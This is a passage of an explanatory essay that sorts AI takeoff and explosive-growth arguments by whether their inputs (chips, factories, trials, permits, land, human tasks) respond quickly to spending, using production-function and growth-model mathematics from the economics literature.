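# Which AI takeoff arguments depend on inputs that money cannot buy quickly

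## Takeoff arguments, their inputs and a test for sorting them

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. Explosive growth is the economic side of takeoff, and usually means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate of about 3%. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years, instead of the roughly 24 years it takes now.

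The best-known early argument for a takeoff comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could then do the same. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists who have since put the argument into equations are less sure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that even the full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the research may run short of an input that better machines do not supply.

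A takeoff argument may depend on chips, electricity, robots, experimental results, permits or willing customers. Some of these arrive soon after somebody pays for them, but others are slow however much anybody pays. An argument for a fast takeoff is weaker the more it depends on the slow ones.

### Three feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the output of a process goes back into it as an input. The fastest loop in the takeoff literature is in software. AI systems help find better algorithms, training data and methods, which produce a better AI system that does more of the next round of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that this loop is short because a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately. The loop is already running in part. At Anthropic, one of the leading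 AI developers, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

A software intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by the software loop alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The loop would still need those chips to run the automated researchers and the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones. It would also need data and time, since a large training run can take three months or more.

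A slower loop enlarges the stock of chips. AI can help engineers design better chips, and it can also earn the money to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the second route, in which more capable AI raises output, the extra output finances more computing power, and that computing power is used to train and run more capable AI. They note that "output" can mean a single AI company's revenue as well as a country's GDP, and in the company sense the loop is clearly already running. The loop needs paying customers, chip factories and electricity, and new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

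In the third loop, machines build the machines that do the work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the full automation of production as the point at which machines can self-replicate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the simplest version of the argument: twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve robot design even slightly, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output. This kind of rapidly accelerating physical production is called an industrial explosion. This loop depends more on physical inputs than the others do. It needs metals, land, energy and a first generation of capable robots, as well as permission to build.

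The loops can reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

### Capabilities and economic effects

A takeoff in AI capabilities need not coincide with a takeoff in AI's impact on the world, and Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures the two separately. Its main measure for capabilities is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and that organisations could complete them within a year if they made it a priority. One of its measures for economic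 impact is the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%.

The capability measure counts tasks that AI *could* take over, so a capability takeoff can happen almost entirely inside data centres. It needs chips, power, data and experiments. An impact takeoff also needs factories, permits, and firms and households that change how they do things. Planning cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Davidson notes that, in the growth model behind the report, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

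Cunningham and colleagues add another way the two could separate. The software loop requires only one narrow ability, improving algorithms. Progress there could accelerate while the broad abilities that customers pay for improve at an ordinary pace, perhaps because the data for them is scarce. The acceleration would also be uneven across the sciences. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect mathematics and computational biology, which rely on reasoning and simulation, to advance faster than drug development and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

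The impact takeoff can also be faster than the capability takeoff. If firms adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, years of postponed economic effects could arrive at once. In either case, slow GDP growth is poor evidence against a capability takeoff. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

### How a scarce input caps output

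Davidson's fourfold limit is an instance of a general result. Economists often describe production from two inputs with this function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are the quantities of the two inputs, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of K. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which is usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1 (equivalently, when ρ is below 0), the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output.

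With α = 0.5, ρ = −1 (so σ = 0.5) and one unit of each input, output is [0.5 + 0.5]^(−1) = 1. If K stays at 1, output rises to 1.33 when L is 2, 1.82 when L is 10, and 1.98 when L is 100. As L grows without limit, its term shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−1) = 2. K is then a bottleneck, an input so scarce that more of the other one hardly helps.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With α = 0.5 and K = 1, it works out as follows.

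| ρ | σ | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

In the usual application, K is physical capital and L is human labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same function to AI research, with computing power as K, the thinking done by AI researchers as L, and the pace of software progress as Y. A ceiling of 32 then means software progress could be at most 32 times as fast as today on the same chips.

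The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so doubling K doubles the highest possible output. Once L is abundant, output can grow about as fast as the supply of K and hardly any faster, so takeoff arguments become sensitive to how quickly someone can obtain more of the scarce input. Slow supply does little harm where another input can replace the scarce one, but it holds back growth when σ is below 1.

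It is safer to assume that ceilings also exist for AI than to rely on exact estimates of their height. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100. These estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff could multiply AI labour by many thousands. Estimates also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because a sudden influx of labour is hard to use at first, but people eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. A ceiling that holds for a year may therefore not hold for a decade.

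### When research feeds on itself

The production function describes output at a moment. For the growth of technology over time, most models of AI takeoff borrow an equation that Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt the speed at which it rises, L the amount of research labour and δ a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ captures what economists call stepping on toes, which means that researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed at which technology rises. The exponent β captures fishing out, which means that people find the easy ideas first. With β = 1 and a constant staff, each doubling of technology takes twice as long as the one before.

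The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research effort, which is how many times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its importance comes from what happens once AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, then the amount of research labour is the amount of computing power C multiplied by A, because the same chips can run more AI researchers as efficiency improves. Putting CA in place of L gives

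dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). On a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last. With β = 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% longer, so the loop still turns but progress fades. (Ord uses the letter r for 1+λ−β. That quantity passes 1 at the same point, but its values are not comparable with those of λ/β.)

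In the equation, A usually stands for efficiency, so, as Ord remarks, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence. The equation also leaves out experiments. Chan and colleagues, who use the same form, omit limits from computing power and data for simplicity. If AI labour and experimental computing power combine as in the production function with σ below 1, total research effort can hit a ceiling, and r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion.

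The value of r also depends on which inputs a modeller allows to grow. Chan and colleagues count only labour because they want to know what happens when the stock of chips is fixed. They therefore get a lower r than they would if they also counted chips and data.

Forethought estimates r at about 1.2 for software (with a range of 0.4 to 3.6), perhaps 4 for chip design, and robustly above 1 for chip production, including the robots that would build the factories. It puts the chances that each loop sustains acceleration by itself at about 50%, 65% and 80% respectively, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. These are rough judgements, and r does not measure how soon acceleration would happen. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Software is the least likely to sustain acceleration but has the shortest generation time, the time one pass around the loop takes,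 while chip production is the most likely but requires building a factory on every pass.

### A test for sorting inputs

A simple test is to estimate how much more of an input would exist within the argument's timeframe if its budget doubled today. The input is capital-responsive if there would be substantially more of it, and slow if there would be hardly any more for physical, legal or social reasons.

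The period has to come from each argument, and it varies widely. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if recent estimates of r held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive within six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a century of technological progress in under a decade. Most arguments in the field therefore use periods between one and ten years.

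| Input | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Up to twice as many for one firm; few extra for all buyers together | Substantially more |
| A new chip factory | Construction under way, no extra chips | Extra factories in production |
| Results of a five-year safety follow-up | None | About twice as many, the earliest after five years |
| A building permit | A better application, the same legal waiting periods | More only if the authorities change the rules or hire staff |
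| Public trust | Little that anyone could count on | Uncertain; it depends mostly on how the technology has performed |

Rented chips show why it matters whose budget doubles. A company that outbids its rivals can get more chips this week, but if every company doubles its budget, they bid for the same machines, and in the short run most of the extra money goes into higher prices. Recent prices are consistent with this. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand hourly rates for four Nvidia AI chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026. Prices have since moved in both directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose to $9.52 an hour in the last week of November, while that of the costlier B300 fell to $10.85.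 Prices like these suggest scarcity, but they don't show how much new supply will follow, or when. Over a year, chips can count as capital-responsive in an argument about one leading company, but mostly not in an argument about the whole industry.

The chip factory is slow over one year and capital-responsive over ten because of its lead time, the time from the decision to pay for something until it is in use. An argument whose period is longer than the lead time can count on the input. The safety follow-up, in which doctors watch patients for five years after a treatment, looks similar in the table, but more money only pays for more patients and more trials side by side. Each trial still takes at least five years. Ten years is therefore enough for an argument that needs many results from parallel trials, but an argument that needs three such studies in sequence, each building on the last,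 requires at least fifteen years at any budget.

Permits and trust have no lead time in this sense, because nobody sells them. An applicant can hire better lawyers, but the law often sets the schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the FDA, the US drug regulator, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and that a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. A legislature could shorten such periods quickly or leave them unchanged for decades. More time therefore makes it possible for the supply of these inputs to grow, but doesn't make it likely.

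### Amodei's list of limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2024) made an earlier attempt to list what limits a very capable AI. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and borrows a question from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so Amodei asks what corresponds to the planes when intelligence is abundant. He names five limits.

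- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors compound in chaotic systems, so even an enormously capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
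- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked and that regulation or misplaced fear held back.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and each bit of computation needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei also argues that other factors severely limit what intelligence can do in the short run, but that it can be used to get around many of them over time. He therefore makes a forecast between the extremes, expecting 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

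Amodei lists what limits the gains from more intelligence, and sorting by what more money cannot speed up groups those limits differently. His list has no separate entry for chips, because the essay starts after the data centre exists, but two of the three feedback loops depend on making more of them. His entry for the speed of the outside world covers both the factory and the five-year follow-up, which respond quite differently to a doubled budget. A laboratory can buy more measurements of some things within weeks, but data that requires a larger particle accelerator has to wait for its construction. Complexity and physical laws are not inputs, since nobody can have more or less of them. They belong in the mathematics, as ideas that get harder to find or as an upper limit on A.

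The two questions converge if money can buy AI labour. Part of a doubled drug-safety budget could then pay for AI systems to look for a laboratory test that predicts the five-year outcome, much as Amodei imagines new methods that replace experiments on live animals. Observing the outcome itself would still take five years, but fewer decisions would have to wait for it. Whether this happens within the period a takeoff argument allows depends on how quickly the test can be shown to be reliable, and the natural evidence for the first such test is a five-year follow-up.

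## Growth models in which investment supplies every input

Standard models of economic growth behave very differently if money can buy AI labour. In their usual form, output comes from capital, labour and technology. A society can invest part of this year's output in more machines and research, but it can't use it to add workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the one before, and living standards rise only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. In the developed world, they have risen about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

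For most of history, labour responded to output. More food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Trammell and Korinek point out that the economist Michael Kremer used this loop to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. If such a curve is extended, it reaches infinity at a finite date. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did this in 1960 with two millennia of population data and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth left that curve decades before the date because richer parents chose to have fewer children. Extra output stopped producing extra workers, and labour became a slow input.

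An AI system that can do a worker's whole job would restore the loop, because its owner could get more workers by buying more chips and machines.

### When labour can be built

Trammell and Korinek's simplest case treats machines and people as perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

In this equation, K is the number of machines, L the number of people, B what one person produces, and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5 and society reinvests 40% of its output. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines grows by 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% a year without new ideas, and human labour shrinks to a negligible part of production. If better technology raises A to 0.75, growth rises to 30%, and if A reaches 1, growth rises to 40%.

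The steady 20% comes from constant returns to scale. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, since someone could build a copy of the whole economy next to the old one. The acceleration comes from ideas, which improve every copy at once.

People could in principle prevent this acceleration by consuming the gains instead of reinvesting them. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent it, because the return on saving keeps rising. The exception is if people lose interest in future consumption quickly enough as they get richer.

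Automating research while people still do the production has a weaker effect in these models. Across the US economy, r (the returns to research effort) is only about a third, so progress slows down even when better technology speeds up research. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the long-run growth rate per person rises by only half. They expect a burst of faster progress before growth settles at that rate, which could speed up the automation of production.

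### Three drivers of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They name three drivers, each of which could produce growth of 30% a year on its own.

**Increasing returns.** Let d be the returns to all the inputs that investment can increase, so that doubling them multiplies output by 2^d. Growth becomes explosive if r + d is above 1, so if r is 0.32, d must be above 0.68. The copying argument suggests that d is 1 when investment can increase every physical input, which is well above that threshold.

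**A fast-growing digital workforce.** Even with technology frozen, growth exceeds 30% if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves. They assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, which put the cost at about $15,000 and the necessary saving rate at 20%, an ordinary figure for a Western country.

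**Rapid automation can produce a burst of growth, but only once.** If AI takes over 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, all workers can move to the remaining tenth, and output rises up to a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in less than about 17 years is growth of more than 30% a year.

The calculation for digital workers is the easiest to check against real inputs. It assumes that the price of computing stays the same however many chips people order, and it leaves out the cost of robots. If demand tripled the price, the necessary saving rate would rise from 20% to 43%. If the brain's work takes ten times as many operations as assumed, which is within the range of estimates, society would have to save everything it produces. The model of a burst of output has a similar weakness, since it assumes practically unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing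 hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They estimated a 10% to 33% chance that land, energy or slow capital accumulation would prevent it.

### How much automation is enough

Full automation is not necessary for an explosion. Davidson and colleagues separate four activities that AI can partly take over, and find that growth becomes explosive if

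f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one area: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), computer hardware research (H) or research on all other technology (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas in its field get harder to find, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

The condition comes from adding up the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour. The increase raises output by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up, and the extra income buys f_Y percent more computing power. It makes software f_S/β_S percent more efficient and chips f_H/β_H percent more efficient, so the same hardware budget runs more AI workers. It also improves general technology by f_A/β_A percent, and the resulting accumulation of capital multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α). If these four effects add up to more than 1%, each increase in AI labour leads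 to a larger percentage increase in the next round.

With β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2, β_A at 3.1 and a labour share of about 0.6, fully automating each activity would contribute as follows.

| Activity | Contribution | What the term takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | Factories, robots, materials, electricity and customers grow with investment |
| Software research | 1 | Enough chips and data to test the extra ideas |
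| Hardware research | 5 | Factories soon make the new designs in volume |
| Other research | 0.54 | Laboratories, trials and adoption keep pace with ideas |

The threshold share of tasks that must be automated is 1/7.54, or 13%, if the share is the same everywhere, 1/6, or 17%, if automation is limited to software and hardware research, and 1/5, or 20%, if it is limited to hardware research.

Hardware has the largest effect on all three results. Its weight is large because, under Moore's law, chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months, growing about five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce. Trammell and Korinek caution that this ratio is right only if the industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere. The ratio also comes from decades in which manufacturers kept building new factories for new chip designs. If a takeoff is too short to build those factories, the hardware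 term contributes nothing during it, and the threshold for automation everywhere rises from 13% to 39%.

The same applies to Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which reaches a singularity (infinite output at a finite date) within six years. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Software then contributes about 1, hardware research 0.25, and the other two activities together less than 0.08. The total is a comfortable 1.33 with hardware and a marginal 1.08 without it. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the argument also depends on the pace of automation.

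The condition has no separate term for data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model data as a by-product of economic activity: an AI gets better at a task as the economy produces more of it. If the capital stock is fixed, automation is slow in the long run, and people keep doing a long tail of tasks because machines are too inefficient at them to be worth their cost. If output can also finance more capital, growth explodes in finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. This result depends on data never going out of date. The model also ties the supply of data to production in the wider economy, so a takeoff confined to data centres could not rely on this source of data.

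### What the models imply about investment

If AI labour is very valuable, investors should already be spending enormous sums on it. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much they should be spending. It combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a rule for how better AI automates tasks, and a growth model in which investment responds to expected returns and rapid expansion costs extra.

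In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compare a modelled optimum for 2025 AI investment of $25 trillion, about 24% of world output, with the $500 billion OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. They explain that the optimum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of it.

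The default simulation also had world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three additions that might lower the model's growth predictions. An R&D externality means that AI developers capture only part of the value they create. Investor uncertainty puts a 50% chance on AI never automating more than 30% of tasks. Labour frictions prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

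The externality alone barely changed initial investment, but adding investor uncertainty reduced it to about 15% of world output. With all three additions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho take this as evidence that explosive growth is more robust than sceptics think, and that the world may be investing too little. They say they can't explain why the optimum is so far from what investors do. Their additions weaken the incentive to invest or strengthen the bottleneck from tasks that AI cannot yet do. The only limit on how quickly money becomes working chips is still the extra cost of rapid expansion, which was already in the model. GATE also leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology. It is cautious in other ways, because it omits general technological progress and a software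 intelligence explosion.

Investors might also hold back because progress is too fast. An innovator earns profits until a rival makes something better, and that period shrinks towards zero if improvements arrive ever more quickly. In several of the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, the weaker incentive to invest keeps research from accelerating even though the resources for it exist.

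### Adjustment costs and construction delays

An adjustment cost is the extra money spent to expand faster. A company that wants twice as many data centres this year can get them by paying overtime and outbidding other builders. A construction delay is a period when new data centres are unavailable however much the company spends.

Erdil and Besiroglu model delay by having actual investment respond gradually, with an average lag, to the money set aside for it. If the lag equals the time scale of growth itself (about three years for an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year), growth falls to 62% of what it would have been. They conclude that one can safely ignore the effect because the other numbers are so uncertain. That is reasonable if growth would otherwise be 100% a year, but growth of 30% would fall to about 19% and no longer count as explosive.

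The model also understates the effect of delay, because it treats some of the investment as productive immediately, whereas a half-built chip factory makes no chips. The table shows how fast an economy would have to grow without any delay to reach 30% a year with one.

| Average delay | If some investment pays off early | If none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 40% |
| 3 years | 57% | 74% |
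| 5 years | 75% | 134% |
| 10 years | 120% | 603% |

Delays of about a year hardly matter, but a fixed ten-year delay would rule out explosive growth in all but the most extreme versions of the argument.

A fixed delay also prevents a singularity. If every investment takes at least three years to pay off, the additions to capital over the next three years depend only on investments already made, which are finite. The same is true of the three years after that, and so on. Growth can keep accelerating, but output never reaches infinity. With Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual response, output still reaches infinity under increasing returns, but later.

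So delays usually postpone an explosion, and they can prevent one within an argument's time frame. They mostly affect hardware and goods production rather than the software loop, and how much they matter there depends on measured lead times for factories and power plants.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent. Its economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so they argue that explosive growth would require only doubling that peak rate, with AI to help. But China was catching up and could copy factories and institutions that existed elsewhere.

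### The knife-edge objection

The economist Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that such results follow trivially from one parameter, α, and change with small differences in its value. Suppose technology is constant and output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital, including AI workers. If α is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades because of diminishing returns, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. Nobody can measure α precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

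The mathematics is right, but the cases take a very long time to diverge, for example when three economies each start out growing by 30% a year.

| α | Growth after capital has risen tenfold | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 27% | 24% |
| 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.05 | 34% | 38% |

At α = 0.95, growth halves only after capital has increased about a millionfold. At α = 1.05, the singularity arrives after 67 years. This time is 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and α's distance from 1, the same form as the timing law in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Whether α is just above or just below 1 determines the distant future but has little bearing on whether the next decade brings explosive growth. A value such as 0.7 would matter a great deal, but it is too far from 1 to be a knife-edge case.

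Technological progress also shifts this threshold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, research makes up for diminishing returns as long as d is above 0.68. That figure assumes an r of 0.32, which Hammond replies will not hold and expects to trend towards zero without a major breakthrough. Hammond also doubts that it applies to a whole economy, since better ideas for making pizza do little for hamburgers and research effort spreads over ever more products. If r fell to 0.1, d would have to exceed 0.9. An economy that can build nearly all its inputs would still meet that condition, but only narrowly.

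Hammond's objection is much stronger against an explosion from software alone. With β_S at about 1, full automation of software research contributes almost exactly 1, the amount an explosion requires. Forethought's range for r in software includes values on both sides of the threshold, so here ordinary measurement error is enough to change the prediction from acceleration to fading progress. This is also the case where physical delays matter least.

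Hammond also argues that AI workers do not buy goods, and that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. The growth models avoid this by assuming that everything the economy produces will find a buyer at a worthwhile price, so willing customers are also an input to these models.

### Land as a fixed factor

The most obvious reason for d to fall below 1 is an input that nobody can make. Trammell and Korinek add one to their model and call it land, though it stands for natural resources in general. They assume that σ between land and everything else is 1, so that land's share of income stays constant. Growth then settles at

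growth rate = rate of technological progress ÷ land's share

Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and their share is not noticeably rising. If capital earns a third of income, income growth of 2% a year implies technological progress of about 1.3% a year. Dividing that by a resource share of 5% gives growth of about 27% a year after full automation, over ten times the current rate but just short of the 30% that counts as explosive. At the present pace of technological progress, a resource share of about 4.4% is enough to keep growth below 30%.

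Land limits growth much less if AI also automates research, because technological progress then speeds up as the economy grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, d is 1 minus land's share of income, so land would prevent growth from accelerating only if it earned more than about 32% of income, over six times its present share.

If σ were below 1, land's share of income would rise as machines became abundant and land became the bottleneck. With σ at 0.5, the share would rise from 5% to 32% after a ninefold increase in machinery per unit of land, which takes a little over eight years at 30% a year. With σ at 0.83, the same rise would require a more than forty-thousandfold increase. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy and other natural resources are often well below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over longer ones. A fast explosion would therefore run into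 the constraint after less growth than a slow one.

All these calculations hold land fixed, but industry is still far from using all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu count about 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of 100 million habitable square kilometres. If land use rose in proportion to output, the economy could grow more than sixtyfold before running out of land, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. Over the one to ten years that most takeoff arguments cover, permission to build is likely to be scarcer than land.

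## Tasks that only people can do

In the growth models above, explosive growth requires investment to supply nearly every input, including labour. Investment can't do that if some necessary tasks still need people. Higher pay for such a task draws workers away from other jobs, but it doesn't enlarge the world's workforce until the next generation grows up.

Economists call these tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the usual example, the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it.

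### How human tasks come to dominate costs

Suppose production needs two tasks, one done by machines and the other by people. Each accounts for half of all costs, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If machines then do ten times as much work, the human task's share of costs rises to 91%. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises to 99%, and doubling the machines' work from there would raise total output by only 0.5%.

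Economists call this shift cost disease, after William Baumol. When something becomes abundant, its price falls, so it makes up less of total spending and further improvements to it matter less. For example, a computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

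*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied the idea to AI. In its model, machines take over more and more tasks, but growth still depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later added machines that keep improving at the tasks they already do. This helps explain why capital's share of income has been fairly stable despite so much automation. The share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when machine work gets cheaper.

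### What free software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) illustrates weak links by estimating that unlimited free software would make people about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP.

The answer comes from the ceiling that scarce inputs put on output when σ is below 1. If the free task used to account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

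At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so a 2% share gives 1/0.98, or a gain of about 2%. The gain is larger if AI makes all cognitive labour free, but it depends heavily on σ.

| What becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour, if it is a third of costs | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive labour, if it is half of costs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

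These figures leave out two effects that would make the gain larger. Free cognitive labour would also produce new ideas through research, and displaced workers would find other jobs. In the case where cognitive labour is a third of costs and σ is 0.3, suppose other labour and capital make up a third each. If the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48% instead of 19%. The example is therefore good evidence that cheap software alone can't cause explosive growth, but weaker evidence that AI replacing half the workforce couldn't.

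### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how weak links have affected growth so far. They use US productivity statistics for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over almost the same period, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They assume σ between tasks is 0.3. Published estimates of σ between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for tasks should be lower, because those estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines.

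No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list tasks that each sector has always needed and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. This measurement, which they call "heroic", suggests that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

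In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, would not have occurred.

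The exact share is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and exceeds 100% if σ is 0.5. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks to 0.1 percentage points a year, and most of the result disappears. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share at around half.

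### Growth if the pattern continues

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Part of each year's output funds new ideas that improve the machines, so firms can automate more tasks and afford more research. They set r to its economy-wide value of one third. One scenario continues the historical pattern of automation, while the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The results for both scenarios are in the March 2026 version of the paper.

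| | Historical pattern | Computer industry's pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | Barely changed | Over 6% |
| Growth in 2040 | Slightly above 2% | Nearly 10% |
| By 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Infinite income, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the historical scenario, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Chad Jones's slides from May include a faster version of the computer scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, still less than half of what counts as explosive.

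Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do every task. If they can, growth explodes in both scenarios. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the historical scenario, these two outcomes would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

The slow acceleration follows from a simple relationship. As long as labour's share of income is stable, growth per person is roughly

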